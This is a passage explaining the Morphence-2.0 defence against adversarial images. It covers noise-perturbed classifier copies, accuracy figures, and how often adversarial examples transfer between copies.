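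In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) raised the noise until retraining could no longer restore a copy's accuracy, then chose a value below that limit. They drew the noise from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve, with a scale of 0.1 for the digit network and 0.05 for the photograph network (standard deviations of about 0.14 and 0.07).

The full system also trains some copies to resist attacks and sends each image to the copy that is most confident about it. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 99.6% for digits and 83.3% for photographs in one setting, compared with 99.7% and 83.6% for the original networks. Like the results of Song and colleagues, these figures are for retrained copies.

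To measure shared mistakes, Amich and colleagues made adversarial images that fooled one copy and counted how many also fooled another. They compared copies retrained on the same images with copies retrained on different versions of them, such as shifted or rotated ones. They used two attacks to make the adversarial images. One changes the image in a single step using the network's gradients, and the other repeatedly queries the network and adjusts the image.

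| Attack and data | Shared mistakes, same training images | Shared mistakes, different versions |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack, digits | 88% | 80% |
| Single-step attack, photographs | 95% | 86% |
| Repeated queries, digits | 52% | 40% |
| Repeated queries, photographs | 84% | 78% |

After noise and the same training, the copies trained on photographs shared nearly all their weaknesses. Changing the training images reduced the overlap by 6 to 12 points. Ordinary mistakes may overlap less, because an attacker searches for weaknesses and may find ones that come from the training data or design that all the copies share.

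More noise generally reduced the overlap, but on the digits it also reduced accuracy, so the scale of 0.1 was a compromise. Amich and colleagues also replaced all the copies with a new set. About 87% of the digit images that had fooled the first set failed against later sets, but about 79% of the photographs still fooled them.
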